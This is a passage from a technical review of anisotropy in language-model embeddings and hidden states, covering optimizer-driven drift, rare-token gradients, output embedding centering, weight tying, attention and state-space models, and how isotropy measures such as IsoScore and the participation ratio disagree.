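| 760M, 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 3 → 58 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 0.385 → 0.392 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 55 → 66 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 0.451 → 0.441 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 54 → 67 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 0.490 → 0.492 |

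Coupled Adam changed the geometry far more than it changed the models' performance. Loss improved in eight of the nine small settings, by at most 0.06, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.007. Both larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam on the smaller datasets and slightly better with four times as much data. Each setting was run only once, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 in loss could easily be due to chance.

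The rise in isotropy is partly built into the method, because keeping the mean near the origin raises the isotropy score. The gain in word similarity is better evidence that the vectors themselves improved, though cosine similarity also depends on the mean's offset from the origin. That gain was much smaller in the large models, where standard Adam already scored about 54.

A very low isotropy score need not mean a worse model. In another experiment, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment by factors from 1/32 to 32, which changes the learning rate of the embeddings. The isotropy score ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99.

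They also trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter models using SGD with momentum, which tests the theory more directly. The mean embedding stayed within 0.01 of the origin and isotropy was at least 0.98, as expected from the vanishing sum. Since the loss function was unchanged, the optimizer must account for most of the drift in these models. Coupled Adam still gave a lower loss than SGD, 2.97 against 3.00 on the largest dataset.

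### Evidence from rare tokens

Earlier experiments had already suggested that rare tokens were the source of the problem. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and split its vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. Early in training, the rare tokens' vectors moved away from the rest, and the other groups followed.

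They then froze the rare vectors at their starting values. Isotropy rose from 0.293 to 0.739 over the whole vocabulary and from 0.426 to 0.840 for the frequent tokens alone, even though training still updated the frequent vectors normally. When they unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, isotropy fell steeply for the rare tokens and then fell for the frequent ones. Freezing is not a practical fix, because the model never learns to predict the frozen tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 814 to 3,018 on rare tokens, although overall perplexity barely changed because those tokens seldom occur.

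To find which gradients were responsible, Yu and colleagues divided the gradient on a rare token's vector $e_r$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=r}(p_r-1)\,h}_{\text{token } r \text{ is correct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t\ \text{not rare}}p_r\,h}_{\text{a non-rare token is correct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t\ \text{rare},\;t\neq r}p_r\,h}_{\text{another rare token is correct}}.$$

Each sum runs over positions in the text, and $p_r$ is the predicted probability of token $r$ at each position. Blocking only the pushes from positions where another rare token was correct left isotropy at 0.317, close to its value in normal training. Blocking the pushes from positions where a non-rare token was correct cut the perplexity of rare tokens to roughly a tenth of its level in normal training. From this, Yu and colleagues concluded that these pushes are the main cause.

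Their remedy, *adaptive gradient gating*, weakens those pushes according to how rarely the token has appeared in recent batches. In a full language-modeling test, it raised isotropy from 0.377 to 0.813 and cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model trained with it generated text containing 345 different rare tokens, compared with 91 for normal training and 300 in the human-written text.

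These results fit the explanation based on Adam. Adam enlarges the pushes on rare tokens, so weakening some of the pushes removes an excess. Under SGD, the pushes balance exactly, and the same change would upset that balance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also attribute the damage done by rare-token gradients to Adam's scaling.

### Centering the output embeddings

The mean vocabulary vector can also cause numerical trouble. Averaging $l_i = e_i \cdot h$ over the vocabulary gives

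$$\bar l = \mu \cdot h,$$

so a long mean vector that lines up with the hidden state makes all the logits large at once. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit, so the loss does nothing to pull the mean back. This also weakens the claim that the offset limits what a model can express. In exact arithmetic, moving every output vector by the same amount changes no prediction.

Computers round numbers, however, and the rounding errors grow with the size of the logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers the probability to 0.091. Such errors can make training break down, a failure known as *output logit divergence*.

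Stollenwerk and colleagues' first remedy, *μ-centering*, subtracts the mean output vector $\mu$ from every output vector after each training step. This leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged, apart from rounding. The second, *μ-loss*, adds a small multiple of $\|\mu\|^2$ to the loss. They compared both with three existing methods: weight decay, which shrinks the weights; z-loss, which penalizes softmax denominators far from 1; and soft-capping, which squeezes logits into a fixed range.

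They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and measured how far the loss rose above its best value on average across those rates. Low sensitivity to the learning rate in small models serves as a proxy for stability in large ones. These are the results for the largest model, with separate input and output matrices and with a single shared matrix:

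| Method | Separate matrices | Shared matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| μ-centering | 0.061 | 0.066 |

Centering clearly beat z-loss and performed about as well as soft-capping, while adding less than 1% to training time. Stollenwerk and colleagues caution that the smaller differences may not be meaningful, since divergence is partly random. The benefit appears mainly at high learning rates, where the untreated models diverge.

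Coupled Adam and μ-centering both keep the mean embedding near the origin. Coupled Adam does this by changing how far the embeddings of rare tokens move relative to those of frequent ones, so it can change what the model learns. When the input and output embedding matrices are separate, μ-centering only removes an offset that has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

### What weight tying changes

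Using one matrix for both input and output is called *weight tying*. GPT-2 and BERT do this, but Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate matrices. The gradient derived above arises only at the output, so it moves the input embeddings directly in a tied model but affects them only through the rest of the network when the matrices are separate.

The output layer also influences the shared matrix more than the input layer does. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, and found that about 70% of the total gradient on its embeddings over the first 1,000 steps came from the output layer. They also compared the released tied model with a version that has separate matrices. After they fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices,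 the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.719 with the separate output vectors and 0.525 with the separate input vectors. The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering, with 0.637 for the output vectors and 0.507 for the input vectors.

To test whether the gradients caused this, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five during training. The shared matrix became more like the separate input matrix (0.216 to 0.222) and less like the output matrix (0.384 to 0.369). Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting.

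Tying may also explain why Coupled Adam does not remove the offset completely. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, the mean vector still had a length of 0.49, about half its length under standard Adam. Output gradients cannot move the mean under Coupled Adam, but gradients that reach the shared matrix through the input layer can, because they need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that these input gradients cause the remaining drift, though they did not test this.

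If tying carries the offset into the input embeddings, models with separate input and output matrices should have less of it there. This fits Shravan's measurements of six input matrices, in which DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, both models with separate matrices, had the lowest average cosines.

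## Whether self-attention itself makes representations anisotropic

Adam's unequal steps explain why vocabulary vectors acquire a common offset. If they also explained the anisotropy of hidden states, the offset would have to spread from the embedding matrices into every layer between them, and it should be weak in models without rare tokens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested the second prediction in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They found high average cosines in models with few or no rare tokens and proposed the attention mechanism as the source instead.

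### Models without rare subwords

Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between randomly drawn hidden states at each layer of five language models that read characters or bytes. Every model had at least one clearly anisotropic layer. CharacterBERT and CANINE-s still predict words or subwords, so their loss still includes rare items. The models that also predict characters or bytes (ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM) seemed to have even higher cosines, the reverse of what the rare-token account predicts. The test is imperfect because letters and bytes also differ greatly in frequency, so these models still have a tail of rare items, though a shorter one.

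The question has also been studied in speech and vision models. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 is far above chance in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but by the formula $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ it requires an offset only half as long as the typical deviation.

The vision results are harder to reconcile with the paper's title. Among four vision transformers, MiT was isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in all its layers. Among the convolutional networks, only ResNet-50 was anisotropic. Godey and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between convolution and attention, but their convolutional group included CvT, a vision transformer with convolutions added. At least two models with self-attention were therefore close to isotropic, so self-attention alone cannot be enough to produce a high average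 cosine.

They also tested whether the common offset explains the cosines by correlating the length of the mean hidden state with the average cosine across each model's layers. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT, CANINE-c and a few others, and concluded that anisotropy does not always come from drift. This doesn't follow, because a high average cosine always means that the vectors share a direction. As in Shravan's ranking of embedding matrices, the length of the mean depends on the scale of the vectors, which here changes from layer to layer, so a fairer test would use the offset ratio $\gamma$.

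### Queries, keys and sharp attention

Trained attention heads are often *sharp*, meaning that they put most of their weight on a few tokens. Sharpness requires large differences between scores. In the mechanism Godey and colleagues suggest, a shared drift in queries and keys helps produce these differences.

They first examined a single untrained transformer block, initialized like BERT's. They fed it random embeddings, all shifted by the same vector, and gradually lengthened that vector. As it lengthened, the attention scores moved away from zero and the attention weights became sharper, though the effect was small until the vector was long. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs, whatever the vector's length.

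They then tracked queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published intermediate checkpoints. In almost every head, the mean query and mean key came to point in similar or opposite directions, which tended to be similar in early layers and opposite in late ones. Over the same period, the dot product of the two means grew in magnitude and attention became sharper in every layer.

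A short calculation shows which part of this drift can sharpen attention. Write each query as the mean query plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar q + a_i$, and each key as $k_j = \bar k + c_j$. Then

$$q_i^\top k_j = \bar q^\top \bar k + a_i^\top \bar k + \bar q^\top c_j + a_i^\top c_j .$$

The first two terms do not depend on $j$, so they cancel in the softmax for token $i$. In BERT, therefore, neither the mean key nor the dot product of the means, which Godey and colleagues tracked through training, affects the attention weights. Drift in the mean query does affect them, because the term $\bar q^\top c_j$ makes every token favor the same keys. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, the first two terms vary with $j$ and do not cancel.

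The mean query can be large without anisotropic hidden states. BERT computes queries as $W_Q x + b_Q$, so the mean query is $W_Q\mu + b_Q$, and the learned bias $b_Q$ could account for all of it even if the mean hidden state $\mu$ were zero. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention needs anisotropy. Sharp attention may cause the drift, the drift may cause sharp attention, or something else in training may cause both.

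### The large Pythia models

Machina and Mercer gave a counterexample in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). They studied Pythia, a suite of language models of many sizes trained on the same text, and found that the large models have isotropic embedding spaces. They attributed this to the final LayerNorm, which training had adjusted toward isotropy.

Godey and colleagues looked at all layers and counted a model as anisotropic if some layers were. Machina and Mercer analyzed last-layer representations, according to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). A transformer can easily be anisotropic in its middle layers and isotropic in its last layer.

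The first group found this when they measured Pythia themselves. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) computed the average cosine at each layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma families. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every size. The last layer was either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic, and among the Pythia models it was highly anisotropic only in those with 160 million parameters or fewer. The two papers' measurements are therefore compatible, although their titles conflict. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports a flat profile of about 0.8 for a Pythia model, which is harder to reconcile with these results. It would matter whether its last vectors came from before or after the final LayerNorm.

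The final LayerNorm can remove a common offset without any change to the layers below. It computes normalized coordinates $z_i$, then applies gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$. If $m_i$ is the average of $z_i$ over many tokens, the biases $b_i = -g_i m_i$ move the mean of the output to zero. The LayerNorm argument of Gao and colleagues does not apply with these biases, because it needs $\sum_i b_i/g_i$ to differ from zero. Here the sum is $-\sum_i m_i$, which is zero because each token's $z_i$ sum to zero. An isotropic last layer is therefore no evidence that the hidden states below it are isotropic.

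Results from the Pythia models also cast doubt on attention as the cause of anisotropy in the last layer. All sizes use self-attention and separate input and output matrices, yet only the smallest models have this anisotropy. In those models it appeared abruptly during training, around the time their predictions began to worsen. Godey and colleagues link both changes to width. When they restricted the rank of the output matrix in several models, prediction error rose once the rank fell below about 1,000, and the representations in the affected Pythia models have fewer than 1,000 coordinates.

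### Gradients along the data manifold

Bernas and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on attention. It assumes that the vectors around any given token lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional manifold, that this manifold does not bend too sharply, and that the vectors cluster near a central point, most tightly for frequent tokens.

Close to that point, the surface is almost flat. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the tangent line takes you only 0.005 away from the circle. In general, a displacement of size $t$ along the tangent comes with a deviation of order $t^2$ perpendicular to it. The gradient of a linear layer is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so it should be larger along the tangent by a factor of order $1/t$. Training then strengthens the layer's response to tangent directions, which biases later gradients further toward them. Any linear layer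 would have this bias, though attention can amplify it.

The derivation is incomplete because it gives only upper limits for the two parts of the gradient, and these do not determine the ratio between the parts. If the error signals along the tangent happened to cancel, the tangent part could be the smaller one.

Evidence for the third assumption is mixed. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's input embedding moved from its average position across training checkpoints. Frequent tokens moved less in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the correlations in the two EuroBERT models were −0.2 and +0.1. These figures describe movement during training, not the spread of a token's hidden states across contexts.

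Bernas and colleagues ran their main test on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The tangent directions cannot be observed, so they used the leading principal components of activations from early checkpoints instead. They then compared the gradient energy per dimension in this subspace with that in one fixed control subspace and 20 random ones, all orthogonal to it and of equal rank.

Early in training, the stand-in usually held at least ten times as much energy per dimension as the fixed control. Many comparisons with the random controls reached the lowest p-value that 20 controls allow, which is 1/21, or about 0.048. The effect mostly weakened later in training. The ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6 in EuroBERT-610m's last layer, for example, although it rose from 225 to 419 in ModernCamemBERT's first layer. Removing the stand-in also tended to make the gradients more isotropic. Early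 in training, removing it from ModernCamemBERT's middle layer raised the gradients' isotropy score by 37%, while removing the control lowered the score by 0.2%.

Matching the rank of the controls leaves a serious confound. The gradient being tested is

$$B = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^\top,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the error signal for token $j$ and $\mu$ is the mean of the early activations. Even if the error signals were random, $B$ would be larger in directions where the activations vary more. The stand-in consists of exactly such directions, and the controls exclude them. Dividing each subspace's gradient energy by its activation variance would show whether anything remains to be explained.

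Subtracting $\mu$ also removes the common offset behind most of the high cosines that Godey and colleagues reported, so this test concerns only the concentration of variance, as in cloud B. Even if the theory is right about that concentration, it may not explain the offset.

### Models without attention

Anisotropy can also appear in models without attention. Mamba is a *state space model*, which replaces attention with a running memory. At each token it updates the memory by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the current input, and computes its output from the updated memory. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) passed sentences through a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and compared the final memory states. The average cosine was 0.9999, which would imply a $\gamma$ of about 100. Sentences about cats and quantum mechanics gave vectors whose first eight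 coordinates differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

Wagh and Singh then trained a small classifier on these states to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. It labeled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. They concluded that the classifier's input was effectively constant, but a classifier trained on the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy on movie-review sentiment, which it could not have done with a constant input. The states do differ in informative ways, but the differences are small compared with the offset.

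The figure of 0.9999 is not directly comparable to those for transformer hidden states, because Mamba's memory is an internal quantity, more like a running store of keys and values than like the residual stream. For Mamba's ordinary outputs, averaged over each sentence, Wagh and Singh report 0.9966 on one set of sentence pairs and 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences, and they do not explain the gap. RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, scored between 0.984 and 0.9985 on the first set. Averaging over tokens inflates these scores because it shrinks the deviations but not the offset. If the deviations are independent, averaging 25 tokens would raise $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 and the cosine from 0.5 to 0.96. Still, this one small model shows that extreme similarity can arise without attention. Wagh and Singh suspect that the shared matrices behind $B_t$ push every input in nearly the same direction,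 but they have not tested this.

A broader comparison separates the architecture from the training. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, studied 21 pretrained models and then replaced most of their weights with random ones, using three standard recipes. They measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that the hidden states of one text use, as a fraction of the maximum. They did not subtract the mean first, so a large common offset lowers the score. These are the averages at the output:

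| Models | Pretrained | Gaussian weights | Xavier weights | Kaiming weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 transformers | 0.416 | 0.233 | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| 9 without attention | 0.274 | 0.705 | 0.654 | 0.663 |
| 6 hybrids | 0.281 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.627 |

With random weights, transformers have by far the least varied hidden states of the three groups. A likely reason is that untrained queries and keys give nearly equal scores, so each head averages over all visible tokens and adds almost the same vector to many of them. In a check with newly built 24-layer networks, the transformer scored 0.16 to 0.27 and Mamba 0.91. Attention therefore has a built-in tendency to make hidden states alike, but training reverses the ranking. On average, pretrained transformers use more directions than their random versions, while the other two groups use fewer. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State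 Space Models* (2025) likewise reports that token features in trained state space models grow more uniform with depth, and faster than in transformers.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

The pretrained models in these comparisons differ in far more than attention. Hoang and colleagues call for matched pretraining runs that fix the data and model size and vary only the use of recurrence and attention. To address the dispute over anisotropy, the runs would also need the same tokenizer, loss, optimizer and weight tying, because each can change the offset of the vocabulary vectors. They would also have to match in width, given the split among the Pythia models, and in the type and placement of normalization. Batch size and weight decay would have to match too, because *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports that larger batches consistently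 raise the effective rank and that lower weight decay substantially reduces it, without consistent effects on performance.

Each model should process the same text, with hidden states recorded at every layer and both before and after the final normalization. Average cosine similarity and $\gamma$ would measure the common offset, and the covariance after centering would measure uneven variance. Both calculations should be repeated without spike tokens, because their massive activations can dominate the variance.

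Replacing attention with recurrence would show whether attention affects anisotropy, but not whether sharp attention is the reason. Comparing two transformers that are identical except that one has query biases could test that. If hidden states drift because drifting gives the queries a nonzero mean, the model without the biases should develop the larger offset.

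## Measures of isotropy and why they disagree

Any such comparison would also depend on how researchers measure anisotropy. They use at least six measures, which can give opposite results on the same vectors. The measures disagree mostly because some respond to the mean $\mu$, some to the covariance $\Sigma$ and some to both.

### Average cosine and the partition score

As shown earlier, average cosine equals the squared length of the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it does not measure the shape of the cloud around its center.

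The *partition score* is less familiar, although it is the isotropy score that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used to test Coupled Adam. Mu and Viswanath built it on a sum that Arora and colleagues had introduced. For a direction $c$ of length 1,

$$Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c^\top x_i}, \qquad I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the sum $Z(c)$ is the same in every direction. If the $x_i$ are output embeddings and $c$ is a hidden state of length 1, $Z(c)$ is the denominator of the softmax, so the score measures how much that denominator depends on the hidden state's direction. Researchers can't check every direction, so they try only the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the $x_i$.

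Expanding the exponential shows what the score responds to:

$$\frac{Z(c)}{n} \approx 1 + c^\top\mu + \tfrac12\, c^\top(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top)\,c .$$

For short vectors, the first-order term $c^\top\mu$ outweighs the higher-order terms, so the score mostly reflects the vectors' common offset. If the vectors are centered, that term is zero, and only their variance can move the score away from 1.

### Counting the directions in use

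The other measures start from the variances along the principal components, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. PC1's share is $\lambda_1/\sum_k\lambda_k$. The *participation ratio* uses all the variances:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero variances, since adding a tiny variance barely changes it.

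*Effective rank* gives weak directions more weight than the participation ratio does. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* defines it as $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of $X$ divided by the sum of all the singular values. When the data are centered, singular values are proportional to the square roots of variances, so weak directions get larger shares than they would if variances were used. Cloud B has a participation ratio of 1.04 but an effective rank of 1.76. With variances in place of singular values, the same formula gives 1.12.

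Papers also differ on whether to subtract the mean first. Without centering, cloud A's participation ratio is 1.04 instead of 3. Cloud B's is also 1.04, so the participation ratio can't distinguish the two distortions.

*Intrinsic dimension* asks how many coordinates it takes to describe a point's position locally. The TwoNN estimator uses each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its two nearest neighbors:

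$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

In high-dimensional data, a point's second-nearest neighbor is hardly farther away than its nearest, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are small and the estimate is high. A curve that winds through three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, no matter how evenly its variance is spread across the three dimensions. Noise can inflate the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at small distances. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data whose true dimension was known.

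### IsoScore step by step

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to measure how far the covariance is from a multiple of the identity. Here is the calculation for cloud B, with $d = 3$:

1. Rotate the data onto the principal components, which removes correlations between coordinates. Cloud B already lies along them.
2. List the variances as a vector, $v = (100, 1, 1)$.
3. Rescale $v$ to length $\sqrt d$, the length of $(1,1,1)$. This gives (1.732, 0.017, 0.017).
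4. Measure its distance from $(1,1,1)$, which is 1.571, and divide by the largest possible distance, $\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)} = 1.592$. The result is the *isotropy defect*, $\delta = 0.986$.
5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions, $k = \left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\right)^2/d = 1.04$.
6. Rescale $k$ to run from 0 to 1. The IsoScore is $(k-1)/(d-1) = 0.02$.

Step 5 gives the participation ratio again. Substituting the definition of $\delta$ makes every square root cancel, leaving $k = (\sum_k v_k)^2/\sum_k v_k^2$. Hence

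$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{PR}-1}{d-1}.$$

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) gives a related simplification in which the defect depends only on the angle between $v$ and $(1,\dots,1)$. The squared cosine of that angle is $\text{PR}/d$. IsoScore therefore adds no information to the participation ratio, but it makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

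### The three clouds again

| Measure | Cloud A (offset) | Cloud B (stretched) | Cloud C (one extreme point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Partition score | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0 or 0.93 |
| PC1's share | 33% | 98% | 99.998% |
| PC1's share without centering | 98% | 98% | 99.998% |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 1.04 | 1.00004 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

Cosine and IsoScore rank A and B in opposite orders because moving the cube changes only $\mu$, while stretching it changes only $\Sigma$. They disagree on cloud C because average cosine weights all nine points equally, but variance depends on squared distance, so the extreme point outweighs the other eight in the variance.

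The partition score for cloud C can take two values because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If the software returns the eigenvector that points toward the extreme point, $Z$ contains the term $e^{1000}$ and the score is zero. If it returns the opposite eigenvector, the extreme point adds almost nothing to $Z$ and the score is 0.93.

### Six tests for a valid measure

Rudman and colleagues derived six requirements for measures of isotropy from its covariance definition. They used simulated data to check IsoScore and four older measures, including the share of variance in the first few principal components, against these requirements. IsoScore met all six.

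| Property | Requirement | Measures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Moving the cloud leaves the score unchanged | Average cosine, partition score |
| Scale | Multiplying an isotropic covariance by a constant leaves the score at 1 | Average cosine, partition score |
| Maximum variance | The score falls steadily to zero as one variance grows | Average cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
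| Rotation | Rotating the cloud leaves the score unchanged | Partition score |
| Dimensions used | The score rises linearly with the number of dimensions in use | All four |
| Global stability | A small, unusual subset does not dominate | Average cosine, variance share |

The first test used 100,000 points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and moved the mean from 0 to 20 in every coordinate. Average cosine similarity rose toward 1, although the shape of the distribution stayed the same. The third test kept the mean at zero and increased one of the ten variances from 1 to 75, and average cosine similarity did not change.

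Average cosine fails the scale test only because it is sensitive to the mean. The main text describes the test data as centered, but the appendix gives a mean of 3 in all five coordinates. Rescaling centered data could not change any cosine. With a mean of 3, raising the variance from 1 to 25 would lower the average cosine from about 0.9 to 0.26, according to the formula $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$.

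The evidence that the partition score fails under rotation is doubtful. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its axes, the score was 0.45, but it was 0.67 after a rotation of 120 or 240 degrees. Rudman and colleagues attribute the change to the approximation, which tries only eigenvectors. But eigenvectors rotate with the data, so the score should have stayed at $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$. The value 0.67 equals $e^{-0.4}$, the score for directions 30 degrees from the true axes. Reading the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of its columns can produce that error, so the fault may lie in the code rather than the measure.

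IsoScore is sensitive to extreme points even though it passes the stability test. That test mixed a line of 1,000 points with a ball that grew to 150,000 points, and the score rose as the ball came to make up most of the data. In cloud C, a single extreme point lowers a perfect cube's score from 1 to 0.00002.

Because IsoScore is unaffected by rotation, it gives the same score whether the variance lies along one coordinate or along a diagonal. It therefore cannot be used to identify outlier dimensions as such.

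### Small samples

With fewer points than dimensions, some directions have no measured variance at all, and chance makes the others uneven. IsoScore then comes out too low. For vectors of similar length, Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for the bias in the participation ratio. When every coordinate is available, as it is in a language model, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

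*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) demonstrated the problem with a 768-dimensional Gaussian whose true IsoScore is 0.86. Its participation ratio is 666, but for a sample of 700 points the approximation predicts a measured ratio of 341 and an IsoScore of 0.44. Getting within 5% of the true ratio would take about 19 points per effective direction, which is nearly 13,000 for this Gaussian but far fewer for a layer whose variance lies in three directions.

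Their correction, *IsoScore\**, mixes the covariance of the small sample $X$ with that of a larger sample $S$ from the same source:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S .$$

The remaining steps are the same as for IsoScore, and $\zeta = 0$ gives the original score. (One passage in the paper swaps the two weights; the algorithm and the experiments use the version above.) With $\Sigma_S$ estimated from 75,000 points, the score became much more stable, even for a sample of 700. Rudman and Eickhoff needed this stability to adjust isotropy during fine-tuning, when each batch is small but a large reference sample is feasible. The method doesn't help a researcher who has only the small sample. Such a researcher usually adds a multiple of the identity to $\Sigma_X$ instead, which pushes the score toward 1.

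Chun and colleagues correct the bias without a reference sample. The usual calculation is biased because it includes products in which the same data point appears more than once, so their estimator averages only over products of distinct points. They tested it on the last-token hidden states of a Llama 3 model for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate was far too low, though it preserved the overall rise and fall across layers. The corrected estimate hardly changed with sample size.

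Noise can push the participation ratio the other way. Some studies average each token's hidden states over several contexts before measuring the spread across tokens. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the error in these averages adds roughly equal variance in every direction, which inflates the ratio. The inflation is greatest in models whose hidden states change most with context, and that variation differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. When models are compared, sensitivity to context could therefore look like extra dimensions. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between the two sets of averages removes this error.

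### Scale, token choice and the first position

Of these measures, only the partition score changes when all the vectors are multiplied by the same number. Cloud B scores 0.0001 at its original size, 0.65 when ten times smaller and 0.995 when a hundred times smaller. Vector length also affects the score in trained models. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments, a model trained with standard Adam scored 0.10, and the length of its mean embedding was 82% of the average embedding length. A model trained with a variant of Coupled Adam that takes larger steps scored 0.09, but the length of its mean embedding was only 5% of the average. The Adam model's score reflects a large offset, while the Coupled Adam model's score mostly reflects long vectors.

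Scaling each token's vector separately before measurement can raise or lower the isotropy score. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) notes that cosine similarity does this scaling implicitly, whereas scaling all vectors by one common factor leaves effective rank unchanged. Scaling every vector in cloud C to length 1 raises its IsoScore from 0.00002 to 0.97, because the extreme point is now the same length as the others. Doing the same to cloud A lowers its score from 1 to 0.50, because putting the points on a sphere removes nearly all the variance along the offset.

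The first token of a text can determine the result on its own. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use "anisotropy" for $p_1$, the largest squared singular value of the uncentered matrix as a share of the total. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. They prove that

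$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Even with $\alpha = 0$, a first token 100 times as long as the others guarantees a $p_1$ of 99% in a text of 100 tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens it guarantees only 50%, so the length of the texts matters too.

Centering does not solve this, as cloud C shows. Delisle and Tan measured centered variance in Llama-3.1-8B, and PC1's share still fell from 97% to 3% without the first token. The result can also depend on whether the tokenizer is set to add the special beginning-of-sequence token that many models expect before the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only when that token was present, while the Gemma 3 models had them either way, but much smaller without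 the token.

### Disagreements that come from the measure

Ethayarajh concluded from average cosine that GPT-2 grows more anisotropic in its upper layers. Rudman and colleagues found no significant fall in IsoScore with depth in GPT-2, BERT or two related models, although all scores were below 0.18. Both results can be right if the offset grows with depth while the variance stays just as uneven. Rudman and colleagues also found much lower average cosines than earlier papers did, and suggest that those papers sampled too few pairs. Sampling error is a weak explanation for a large gap, because the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is at most 0.03. Differences in the text or the choice of tokens seem more likely.

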